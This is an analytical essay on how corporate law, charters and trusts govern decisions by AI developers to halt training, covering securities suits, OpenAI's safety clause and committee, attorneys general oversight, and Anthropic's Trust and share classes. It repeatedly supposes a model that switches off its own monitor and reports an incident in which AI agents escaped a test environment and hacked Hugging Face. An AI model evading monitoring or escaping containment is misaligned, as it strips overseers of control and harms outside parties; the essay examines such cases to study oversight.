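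Suppose Larkfield sells 1.127 billion shares at $83 without disclosing that it has already decided to halt its main training run. When the news comes out, the price drops to $70. The buyers could claim up to $13 a share, or about $14.7 billion if none of them had sold, minus any part of the drop that Larkfield proves had another cause. Larkfield would pay most of that, so the cost would fall largely on its remaining shareholders.

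Rule 10b-5 also covers later statements, such as what a chief executive tells analysts. It is harder to use, because the investor must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, that investors relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Silence alone is generally not enough. If Larkfield halts a run and says nothing, it may not have made a false statement, but it risks liability if it also says that its next model is on schedule.

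Investors who buy Anthropic's shares would struggle to claim they weren't warned about the company's purpose. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic described its balancing duty and called its governance structure "novel". Mowshowitz titled one section of his commentary on the original filing "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". According to a count Chakravorti cites, about 30% of the original filing's 240,000 words dealt with risks.

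Warning that it might sacrifice profit does not excuse a company from disclosing a sacrifice it has already decided to make. Courts have allowed suits over risk warnings that described something as a possibility when it had already happened. Anthropic announced its six-week delay soon after its listing, so an investor might ask when the company decided on it. But the share price rose after the announcement, and an investor who lost no money because of the delay has nothing to claim.

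Investors can also sue when a company overstates its caution. Suppose Larkfield tells them that it stops any run in which a model evades monitoring, but it lets such a run continue. If the stock falls when the truth comes out, investors can sue because the statement was specific. They probably couldn't sue over a general statement that Larkfield takes safety seriously, because courts regard such language as too vague for investors to rely on.

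The risk of these suits gives a company's lawyers good reason to replace "we will stop" with "we may consider stopping". A developer that publishes its failures in detail also supplies evidence that can be used against it. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The 1995 law that protects many forecasts from these suits gives little protection here, because it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

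### Contracts and creditors

Customers, suppliers and lenders can sue for breach of contract regardless of how the company's directors balanced competing interests. If Larkfield had promised a customer its next model by March and then paused until June, it would owe damages unless the contract allowed for the delay. An excellent record of the board's deliberations would not change that, though the directors normally would not be personally liable. A clause that clearly allows delays for safety would be a better defense than a general clause about events outside the company's control, since Larkfield chose to pause.

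A contract could also require a company to pause. If Larkfield's agreement with a government customer required it to halt training after a serious test failure, the customer could enforce that requirement. Members of the public generally cannot enforce a voluntary safety policy that a developer posts on its website, because they are not parties to any agreement that contains it.

The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Gheewalla* (2007) that creditors of an insolvent company can bring derivative suits against its directors, because the company's losses reduce what creditors can recover. Creditors cannot sue on their own behalf for breach of fiduciary duty, and while the company is solvent they must rely mainly on their contracts.

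Section 367 seems to limit creditors' ability to sue at a PBC. A creditor who owns no shares cannot meet the minimum shareholding for a suit to enforce the balancing duty, even though the stockholders' shares may already be worthless. The creditor could still sue on other grounds, such as a director using the pause to help a rival.

This is a remote concern for a developer as rich as Larkfield. Large computing commitments do not by themselves make it insolvent, because it will get the use of the computers for most of the money. A smaller developer could run out of money much sooner, but its lenders probably would not wait to sue, since they could instead demand control of the board in return for new money, as MPower's lenders did.

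## OpenAI's charter, its Foundation and the attorneys general

Larkfield's directors had to consider their stockholders' financial interests even though the model they were training had been switching off its own monitor. OpenAI Group's charter would forbid its directors to consider such interests in the same situation.

OpenAI accepted this rule under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. In December 2024 it had proposed that a PBC run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work in fields such as health care and education. According to Latsonas, the attorneys general raised the possibility of blocking the plan. A campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups pressed them to act. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that removing the nonprofit's control would violate its directors' duty to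 its beneficiaries. OpenAI agreed in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October the attorneys general let the restructuring proceed in return for 20 concessions.

### What the directors may consider

Before the restructuring, OpenAI's business was a limited liability company whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. In a second letter to the attorneys general, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that a PBC's directors would by default only have to balance the two. The campaign argued that letting the nonprofit replace the directors would not solve this, because their successors would have the same duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. This overstates the problem, since a duty to balance rarely requires directors to choose profit, but the campaign was right that it would not require them to choose safety. It asked for a charter clause that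 put the mission first in every decision.

OpenAI accepted such a clause for decisions on safety and security. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, OpenAI Group's directors must decide these issues by the mission alone and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule binds members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured the same commitment, according to her announcement in WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*.

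The words "any other interest" exclude the interests of employees and customers as well as those of stockholders. Directors would normally consider employees and customers in their own right under Section 365(a), but in a safety decision at OpenAI they consider them only as part of the humanity that the mission is supposed to benefit.

In a safety decision, OpenAI's directors can probably still consider money, but only as a means to the mission, which is the reverse of the rule at an ordinary company. For example, humanity might be worse off if a halt bankrupted OpenAI and left the field to a careless rival. A board that wanted to release a risky model could exploit this by arguing that the revenue would pay for safety research, though it would have to believe the argument.

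OpenAI Group's directors apply ordinary balancing to everything else, so a lot depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026) criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its interpretation. The clause clearly covers releasing a model that failed a hacking test, but it is less clear whether it covers a cut to the safety team's budget, or a computing contract so expensive that the company could not afford a delay. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) also expressed regret that the clause does not explicitly cover lobbying.

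### How a halt would happen

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not OpenAI Group's. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of OpenAI Group, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The committee can require safety measures, up to and including halting a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

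The committee's power to stop training is less certain. The California Attorney General's agreement mentions halting releases but not training runs. But it puts model development under the committee's oversight and provides for "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. That right seems broad enough to cover starting or resuming a dangerous run. However, the details are in a September 2024 board resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which OpenAI has published.

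If the committee orders a halt, OpenAI Group has to obey because it agreed to in the contract. The committee cannot give orders directly to the company's engineers, who work for a different corporation. Since 2024, Section 122(18) of Delaware's corporation law has allowed a company to agree with a stockholder not to take certain actions without approval. The committee's right is therefore more legally secure than a veto that Larkfield gave an evaluator who owned no stock.

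If OpenAI Group defied the committee, the Foundation could sue for breach of contract, but replacing the company's directors would be faster. The Foundation holds special Class N stock, which gives its board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* confirms that the Foundation can replace them at any time. The new directors could then dismiss a chief executive who refused to stop.

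Other stockholders can also remove directors, but they cannot choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain, citing the company's certificate of incorporation, reports that removal requires a two-thirds stockholder vote and that other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. If votes follow those stakes, removing a director whom the Foundation supported would require the votes of about nine-tenths of all other shares, including Microsoft's. With that many votes, investors angry about a halt could remove three of the nine directors within 12 months, and the Foundation would fill their seats.

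Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more data had held up others. He said it had met no pushback. Its powers therefore remain untested in a dispute, and the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

It is also small for its job. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with campaign lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes it as four part-time volunteers without permanent staff. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. He should be able to judge test results himself, but he still needs someone at the company to send them.

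### Does the charter rule fit Section 365(a)?

Under OpenAI's charter, directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in some decisions, although these are one of the three interests that Section 365(a) requires them to balance. Section 102(b)(1) allows a charter to limit directors' powers, but not in ways contrary to Delaware law.

An opponent of the clause could reasonably argue from the PBC statute's wording that the legislature did not want companies to opt out of the balancing required by section 365(a). Section 365(c), on exculpation and indemnity, lets a charter provide otherwise, but section 365(a) has no such exception.

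OpenAI would reply that Section 141(a), which the California agreement cites, lets a charter change how a board directs the business. If Section 365(a) applies to how directors run the company over time, rather than to each decision, a company could put safety first in a limited set of decisions and still comply by balancing all three interests in its pricing, hiring and investment. Vice Chancellor Laster also suggested in *McRitchie* that a charter might redirect directors' duties even at an ordinary corporation, which supports OpenAI's argument.

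A Delaware court would probably uphold the clause. Investors who bought stock after the restructuring could have read it first, and the state's attorney general negotiated for it. Her approval does not bind a judge, though, and no court appears to have ruled on the point.

If the clause is valid, it makes a halt easier to defend. If a stockholder complained that the directors had ignored the cost, the directors could answer that they were following the charter.

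The clause also makes the safe harbor harder to apply. Section 365(b) protects decisions "implicating the balance requirement", and a plaintiff could argue that this excludes decisions in which the clause forbids directors to balance interests. The directors would then have to rely on the business judgment rule, which would probably also protect them.

It is also unclear what OpenAI's directors must know for their decision to count as informed. If they followed the usual advice to record that they had studied all three interests, the record would show that they had considered something their charter told them to ignore. The $20 billion cost estimate that would help protect Larkfield's board could be used as evidence against OpenAI's board. OpenAI's directors would be wise to ask for financial figures only where these affect the mission, for example to judge whether the company would survive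 the halt, and to explain this in their minutes.

The clause matters more when directors decide not to stop. Under ordinary balancing, the safe harbor protects a board that continues training for the revenue as much as one that halts. OpenAI's directors would violate their charter if they continued for the revenue. If they did so knowingly, a court could find bad faith, which exculpation does not cover. Section 365(c) would not help them much, because it excuses a failure to balance, whereas their violation would be balancing when the charter prohibited it.

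Few stockholders have a reason to bring that case, since they would be suing to have their own interests ignored. A stockholder who did sue might not need the 2% stake that Section 367 requires at a private PBC, because that section covers only suits to enforce the balancing duty.

A stockholder who opposed a halt might instead sue the Foundation, which Section 365(b) does not protect. Section 144, as amended in 2025, treats a stockholder that can choose a majority of the board as a controlling stockholder, and controlling stockholders can owe duties to the other stockholders. But the section also shields them from damages for carelessness, and disloyalty would be hard to show because a halt would cost the Foundation money too. Not For Private Gain estimates that the Foundation's stake may have fallen to 22.3% after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. With that stake, the Foundation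 would bear nearly $4.5 billion of a $20 billion loss.

### Directors who sit on both boards

In September 2026, before Christiano joined, the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of OpenAI Group. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

In safety decisions, directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group must put the mission first in both roles, which limits the conflict between their legal duties. The conflict would be sharper if somebody offered to buy OpenAI Group. As directors of the company, they would have to balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, but they would have to put the mission first when deciding whether the Foundation should approve the sale.

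The bigger problem is that the directors supervise themselves. If OpenAI Group's board ignored the committee, the Foundation's board would have to decide whether to remove the Group's directors, and most of those voting would be deciding on their own seats. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about delays is some evidence against Weissman's claim, though Kolter is the one director who did not sit on both boards.

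Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer. A delayed model could cost those businesses money. Whether the two men would count as interested under the safe harbor depends on how much they stood to lose. The California agreement requires a majority of independent directors but lets OpenAI Group's board decide who is independent.

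The Foundation has a financial reason to favor speed as well. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee. The charter clause requires members to ignore stockholders' interests, and the Foundation is a stockholder. But the Foundation also spends its money on charity, so a member could argue that a lower share price would reduce its grants and harm the mission.

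OpenAI promised both attorneys general that by late October 2026 a second person would serve on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. Christiano seems to satisfy Delaware's condition, which requires two such directors, because he has only a non-voting observer's seat at OpenAI Group. California's agreement refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), which could mean that someone already on the board in October 2025 must give up a seat at the company. The Foundation's announcement does not address this.

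### What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorneys general have power over OpenAI mainly because the Foundation is a charity. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here all of humanity. The PBC statute gives her no similar role at OpenAI Group. Latsonas says she can sue if OpenAI deviates from its duty to humanity, but she would normally have to do so through the Foundation. For example, she could sue if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

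California's attorney general can also go to court over the agreement, and the Superior Court in San Francisco hears any disputes. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which Delaware law does not require of PBCs.

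The Foundation must give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in its Class N rights. He can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. But he cannot veto the plan, so if he objected he would have to persuade a judge, probably quickly.

Neither attorney general appears to be entitled to notice of individual safety decisions, so they might never find out that the committee had considered a halt and decided against it. Not For Private Gain therefore proposes that they require records made at the time of the decision, showing that the committee considered only the mission.

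OpenAI could change the safety clause by amending its charter, but only with the Foundation's written approval. The California agreement requires 21 days' notice of some changes but does not specifically list this one. OpenAI might argue that it could delete the clause without notice if it left the mission unchanged. California could reply that the clause is one of the agreed terms. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". The Foundation's board can also decide to give up the Class N stock altogether. Either attorney general could challenge that decision as a breach of the directors' duty to the mission.

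The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles on the company's website, contains a promise that could lead to a much longer pause. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The California agreement requires OpenAI Group to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The campaign welcomed this but noted that the promise would have to be in the company's legal charter, the certificate of incorporation, to be legally binding.

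### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to remove Altman and undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business. On May 18, 2026, a federal jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The verdict found that Musk sued too late. It did not establish whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the charter's safety clause is enforceable. Musk's delay also gives OpenAI no obvious defense if an attorney general sues over a safety decision made after the restructuring.

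The trial produced some of the best public evidence about how the new structure works, including Kolter's account of the delays. Taylor testified that OpenAI Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argues that his description ignores the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. But Taylor had been asked about safety research staff, so he may not have been thinking about oversight.

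### The campaign's objections and the officials' answer

The campaign says the final deal is much better than OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It regrets that the nonprofit no longer has the right to govern artificial general intelligence once OpenAI builds it. It also doubts that the Foundation is using the powers it kept.

The campaign's main evidence is a July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the AI agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. Because of incidents like this, the campaign rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the safety clause.

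The attorneys general could reasonably investigate whether that rating is right, but the published facts do not prove a violation. The clause controls which interests the directors may consider, but directors who follow it can still misjudge a danger, and employees may have made most of these decisions without asking the board. To prove a violation, an attorney general would need emails or minutes showing that directors considered revenue or some other forbidden interest.

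The attorneys general answered their critics when they announced the deal in October 2025. Rob Bonta of California said the concessions ensured OpenAI would use its charitable assets "for their intended purpose", according to Claims Journal (2026), and predicted that safety would come first. Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security" and warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Their power to sue reasonably answers the objection that nobody can enforce the mission. It does less to address the worry about overlapping boards, because the attorneys general depend on those same directors for much of their information.

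### A stock market listing

OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In August its chief financial officer told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no amendments to the company's charter.

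A listing could well require charter amendments, as Anthropic's did. The Foundation would have to approve most new stock with a vote on directors, along with any amendment that harmed its Class N rights in particular. The campaign has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing. Investors may be able to read that contract for the first time, because a company that sells shares to the public generally has to file its material contracts with the registration statement.

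## Who elects Anthropic's directors and who can override the Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the stockholders elect the other three. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, its founders have had enough votes to decide who fills the stockholders' three seats. At OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors.

Public investors who dislike a pause therefore can't vote the board out. The founders and employees might be able to, if they act together against the Trust.

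### The trustees

The Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), a post by lawyers who helped design the Trust, it supplements the ordinary PBC form, and its power rests on a special class of shares. It is a purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. Because no beneficiary can sue the trustees, the trust agreement gives the power to enforce its terms to the company and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough.

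Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Zinner reports that they must give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice, and that trustees serve one-year terms that can be renewed without limit. Notice does not give the committee a veto, so neither the founders nor the investors can ordinarily keep somebody out. Because terms are annual, a majority of the trustees could decline to renew a colleague they disagreed with.

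Turnover among the trustees has been high. Of the five people who became trustees in 2023, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Another of the five, Paul Christiano, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) but was no longer a trustee by October.

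Shah chairs the Trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October. When the company went public, the fifth seat was empty and two of the four trustees had served less than six months.

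None of the four trustees made a career in AI research. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This matters because, if directors stopped a training run, the trustees might have to judge whether they had good reasons. The trustees can ask experts, as directors can, but they would be relying on advice about a technical dispute between people who know much more than they do.

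### What the Trust can do

The Trust's power is almost entirely the power to choose directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can't order a training run to stop or restart, but they can advise the directors and replace those who won't listen. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, calls the Trust opaque and says that it can stop company decisions, though it can do so only indirectly, through the directors.

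Before the listing, the company also had to warn the Trust about some major steps, which, according to loops, included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. The warning gave the trustees time to act through their directors.

The Trust elects directors to Anthropic's board with a single Class T share. It held 1,000 of these shares until September 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one without changing the Trust's power. The share earns no dividends and never expires.

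The Trust's power to elect directors grew in stages. Anthropic told TIME in 2024 that the Trust could then elect one of five directors and would be able to elect three of five by that November. The board now has seven seats, and according to Zinner, the Trust gained the right to elect four of them in February 2026.

The Trust has not always fully used that right. In October, its directors were Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

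While the fourth seat was empty, the Trust's three directors could not start a pause that everyone else on the board opposed, because Dario Amodei could break a tie. The trustees could have changed this at any time by filling the seat.

### The designated director

Even on a full board, the Trust's four-to-three majority is weakened by its limited control over one of its four seats, held by a "designated" director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, explains that the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the Trust's choice for that seat or to let the Trust remove that director without cause, meaning without an accusation of misconduct. Either refusal sends the question to a vote of Anthropic's employees.

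The Trust can therefore be sure of choosing only three of the seven directors alone. It needs the committee or the employees to agree on the fourth. If the designated director sided with the three directors elected by stockholders, the four would have a majority, and the Trust might not be able to replace him.

The founders may also have influence over the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Anthropic said in its filing that it is one, so it could put Dario or Daniela Amodei on the committee that checks the Trust.

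### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes, the same as Class A | None, except where the law requires it |
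| F | The founders' company (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four directors |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The general vote covers ordinary stockholder business, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. The Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, so Anthropic can issue any amount of new stock without weakening the founders' control over it.

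Seven people control that share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, names them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since it began and often appears as a co-founder in its publicity, but he has no say in how the LLC votes.

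The seven founders also own about 240 million shares each of ordinary Class A stock, or 1.68 billion in total. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all in Class N stock. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 5% in Class N. That leaves at most about 12 billion Class A shares, and the founders own roughly 14% of them. If all seven vote the same way, their Class A stock adds about 7 percentage points to the 50.1%, for a total near 57%.

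Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Lichtenberg notes that a founder can give away 98% and still help decide how the Class F share is voted.

### The 2023 failsafe

When Anthropic announced the Trust in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it called the arrangement an experiment and expected to change it. Most changes would need the trustees' agreement, but "failsafe" provisions let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

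The stockholder supermajority needed to override the Trust would increase as the Trust gained power. The reasoning was that a new institution is likely to contain mistakes, so it should be easier to correct at first. Later there would be less to correct, and more at stake if stockholders got rid of the Trust for the wrong reasons.

Anthropic didn't say how large the supermajorities were. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, got the company's charter from the state of Delaware in 2024 and published the figures there in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The threshold was 75% of the voting stock until one year after the Trust's power had fully phased in, and 85% after that. In either period, stockholders could instead use a combination of separate votes by several classes of stock.

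Under the schedule Anthropic gave TIME, the phase-in would have ended in November 2024, and the threshold would have risen to 85% a year later.

Opponents of an override need a little over 25% of the votes to block it if the threshold is 75%, but only a little over 15% if the threshold is 85%. The alternative route could make either threshold less important, because a group with 20% of all the votes might not have enough votes in any one class to block an override through that route.

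### Before the listing in 2026

According to a 2026 press report, holders of 85% of the voting power could remove the Trust, which matches the later of Stein-Perlman's figures. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that also said a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the arrangement. The paper presented this "kill switch" as an advantage over OpenAI's structure.

In October, loops read the charter that Anthropic had amended a few weeks earlier and found no way for other stockholders to override the Trust. The charter let the company convert the Class T share into ordinary stock, but only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published.

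Under Section 242(b) of Delaware's corporation law, the holders of a class of stock get a separate vote on any charter amendment that harms the special rights of their class. The Trust is the only holder of Class T stock, so an amendment taking away its power to elect directors would ordinarily fail if the trustees voted no, however many other stockholders voted for it.

A supermajority requirement in the charter could therefore have been an extra hurdle rather than a way around the trustees. To get around them, stockholders would have needed some power over the Trust itself. The trust agreement might, for example, have let 85% of them dissolve the Trust, replace its trustees or direct how the trustees voted the Class T share. Or the charter could have said from the beginning that the share would lose its rights after a certain vote, but loops found no such clause.

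So both accounts could be right. An investor could have had a real override in 2026 that nobody would find by reading the charter.

The charter also mentioned a Voting Agreement that the Trust seemed to be a party to. That agreement was private too, and loops thought it might oblige the Trust to choose directors in certain ways. If so, the trustees had less freedom than their four seats implied.

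Meanwhile the founders were preparing to take over most of the general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve special stock for them. Investors voted to give up control before the public could buy any shares.

### Who must agree now

Since the listing, the answer depends on what somebody wants to change.

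Only the Trust can remove a director it elected without cause. Section 141(k) reserves that vote for the class of stock that elected the director, so the founders' 50.1% doesn't count. For the designated director, the nominating committee or the employees must also agree to the removal.

Removal for cause is different because Section 141(k) doesn't reserve that vote for the class that elected the director. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the founders could probably remove a Trust director who had committed fraud or abandoned the job. But courts expect serious misconduct, and voting for a pause after reading the safety reports wouldn't qualify. A judge could reinstate a director who was removed for that vote.

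In the ordinary process for changing the charter, the board must propose the amendment and a majority of the general vote must pass it. The founders control that vote. The Trust must also consent if the change harms the Class T share, and its directors can block the proposal at the board if they vote together. A merger could also eliminate the Trust's share, but the board must approve that too.

None of this would stop an override that Anthropic had written into the arrangement from the start, and there seems to be one. Mowshowitz read the October filing closely and concluded that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the Trust. On that reading, the founders need the employees' Class E stock to do it. Popular AI similarly describes Class E as carrying a vote on specified protections, and the cover of Anthropic's filing limits that vote to "certain limited matters".

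This is a large change from 85% of investors. The founders now have more votes in the general vote than everyone else combined, so investors who disliked the Trust couldn't reach even a simple majority without the founders.

Keeping the old threshold would have had much the same effect. If an override still took 85% of the general vote, the founders could block it by themselves. If they wanted it, their 57% would leave them 28 points short, and they would need about two-thirds of the Class A votes held by everyone else. They don't have to seek those votes if the override relies on employees instead of investors.

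Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, but they would have no vote on ending the Trust. Their Class N stock votes only where the law requires it. Section 242(b) of Delaware's corporation law would give them a class vote on a charter amendment that would harm the rights of Class N shares, but ending the Trust would not change those rights.

### An attempted override during a pause

Suppose Larkfield has Anthropic's charter and a full board, and its directors have voted five to two for the six-month halt. The majority consisted of all four Trust directors and one of the three directors elected in the general vote.

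Larkfield's public investors want the run restarted. Even if all of them vote to replace directors, they will lose, because they have only about 43% of the general vote. The company's largest business partners own more than a quarter of its stock but can't vote at all. They can complain to the founders, sell their shares or refuse to invest more money, and a refusal to invest could worry a company with large computing bills.

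If four of the seven founders want to restart the run, they control the Class F share and can replace one director who supported the halt. The board would still favor the halt, though only by four to three, so the run would stay stopped.

The founders might also disagree with each other, which seems likely in a dispute about whether a model is dangerous. If most of them can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders want to restart, three don't and one won't decide. If Class A holders vote 70% to 30% for new directors, the Class F votes split the same way and the public investors win. A divided group of founders therefore lets investors fill the three general seats, but not a fourth.

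The halt now depends on the designated director. If he changes his mind after two months of lost sales, the board can vote four to three to restart the run. The trustees may want to replace him with someone more cautious, but the nominating committee can refuse, and Larkfield's employees would then decide. The committee can only obstruct the Trust, so it cannot remove the director while he supports the halt.

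Founders who control the general vote could also try to change the bylaws, the company's internal rules. Section 141(b) lets bylaws require more than a simple majority for board decisions, so a new bylaw might require five of seven votes for a halt. If the six-month halt was due to expire, four votes would no longer be enough to extend it.

A controlling stockholder did something similar at the retailer Sears Hometown. When its board planned to liquidate the business, he used his votes to remove two directors and adopt a bylaw that made the plan much harder to approve. Vice Chancellor Laster applied enhanced scrutiny and upheld those steps in 2024, because the stockholder sincerely believed that the plan would destroy value and had responded reasonably. But Laster also held that a controlling stockholder who uses his votes to change the company's course can't knowingly harm the company. Larkfield's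 founders would have to explain why restarting a model that disabled its monitor was reasonable. Such a bylaw would also weaken the Trust's majority, so the charter might forbid it.

If none of this works, the founders can ask the employees to help them overrule the Trust. How hard that is depends on the vote required. If a simple majority of employee votes were enough, half the staff would have to side with the Trust to block the founders, but if the founders needed two-thirds, just over a third of the staff could block them.

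Employees would have reasons to vote either way. Many people join a safety-minded developer because they worry about AI, and some of them would know exactly what the model had been doing. But they also tend to own the company's stock, so a long halt could cost them a lot of money, and the founders are their bosses.

The closest precedent is OpenAI's crisis in 2023, when the board fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and huge pressure from investors. Anthropic's employees, unlike OpenAI's, have a vote, so they might not need to threaten to resign. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's board had given its staff only a vague explanation, whereas Larkfield's directors could show theirs the test results.

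An override would also take time, because Larkfield would have to organize the vote and the founders would have to persuade people. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, could easily end before an override, but a six-month halt might not.

The halt could also end without any override if the trustees stopped supporting it. A majority of them could remove one of the three other Trust directors, without cause or anyone's permission, and appoint someone who wanted to restart. Directors who pause therefore need the trustees' support more than the investors'.

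### Is the Trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the Trust in 2024, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that Anthropic cited the Trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, but kept the important terms secret. Stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Outsiders didn't know how many stockholders had to agree, so they couldn't tell whether the Trust would survive a serious disagreement with investors. He wrote that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything "that stockholders don't like".

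He hedged his claim with "maybe" in the title, and his main argument was that nobody outside could check. After he got the charter, he wrote that his concerns "all still stand in some form", but that finding nothing worse was slightly good news.

Other critics worried about who might gather enough votes to override the Trust. Amazon and Google owned a lot of stock. An activist investor might also buy enough shares to help reach the threshold, install managers who cared only about profit, and then sell at a higher price.

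The designers' answer was the one they had given in 2023. They didn't yet know how the Trust would work, so somebody had to be able to correct it, and the rising supermajority requirement would stop investors from doing so casually. This is a reasonable defense of having some override, but it didn't answer the complaint about secrecy, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed the threshold readers needed to judge the safeguard.

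Under the charter in force since the listing, outside stockholders can't remove the Trust or any director it chose as long as the founders agree among themselves. Amazon and Google can't vote on general matters. An activist who spent several hundred billion dollars to buy every Class A share that the founders don't own would have only 43% of the general vote.

Anthropic has now told the public how many directors the Trust elects, how trustees join and what each class of stock can do, which partly answers the complaint about secrecy. In 2024, Stein-Perlman had to request documents from the state, and he learned much less from them.

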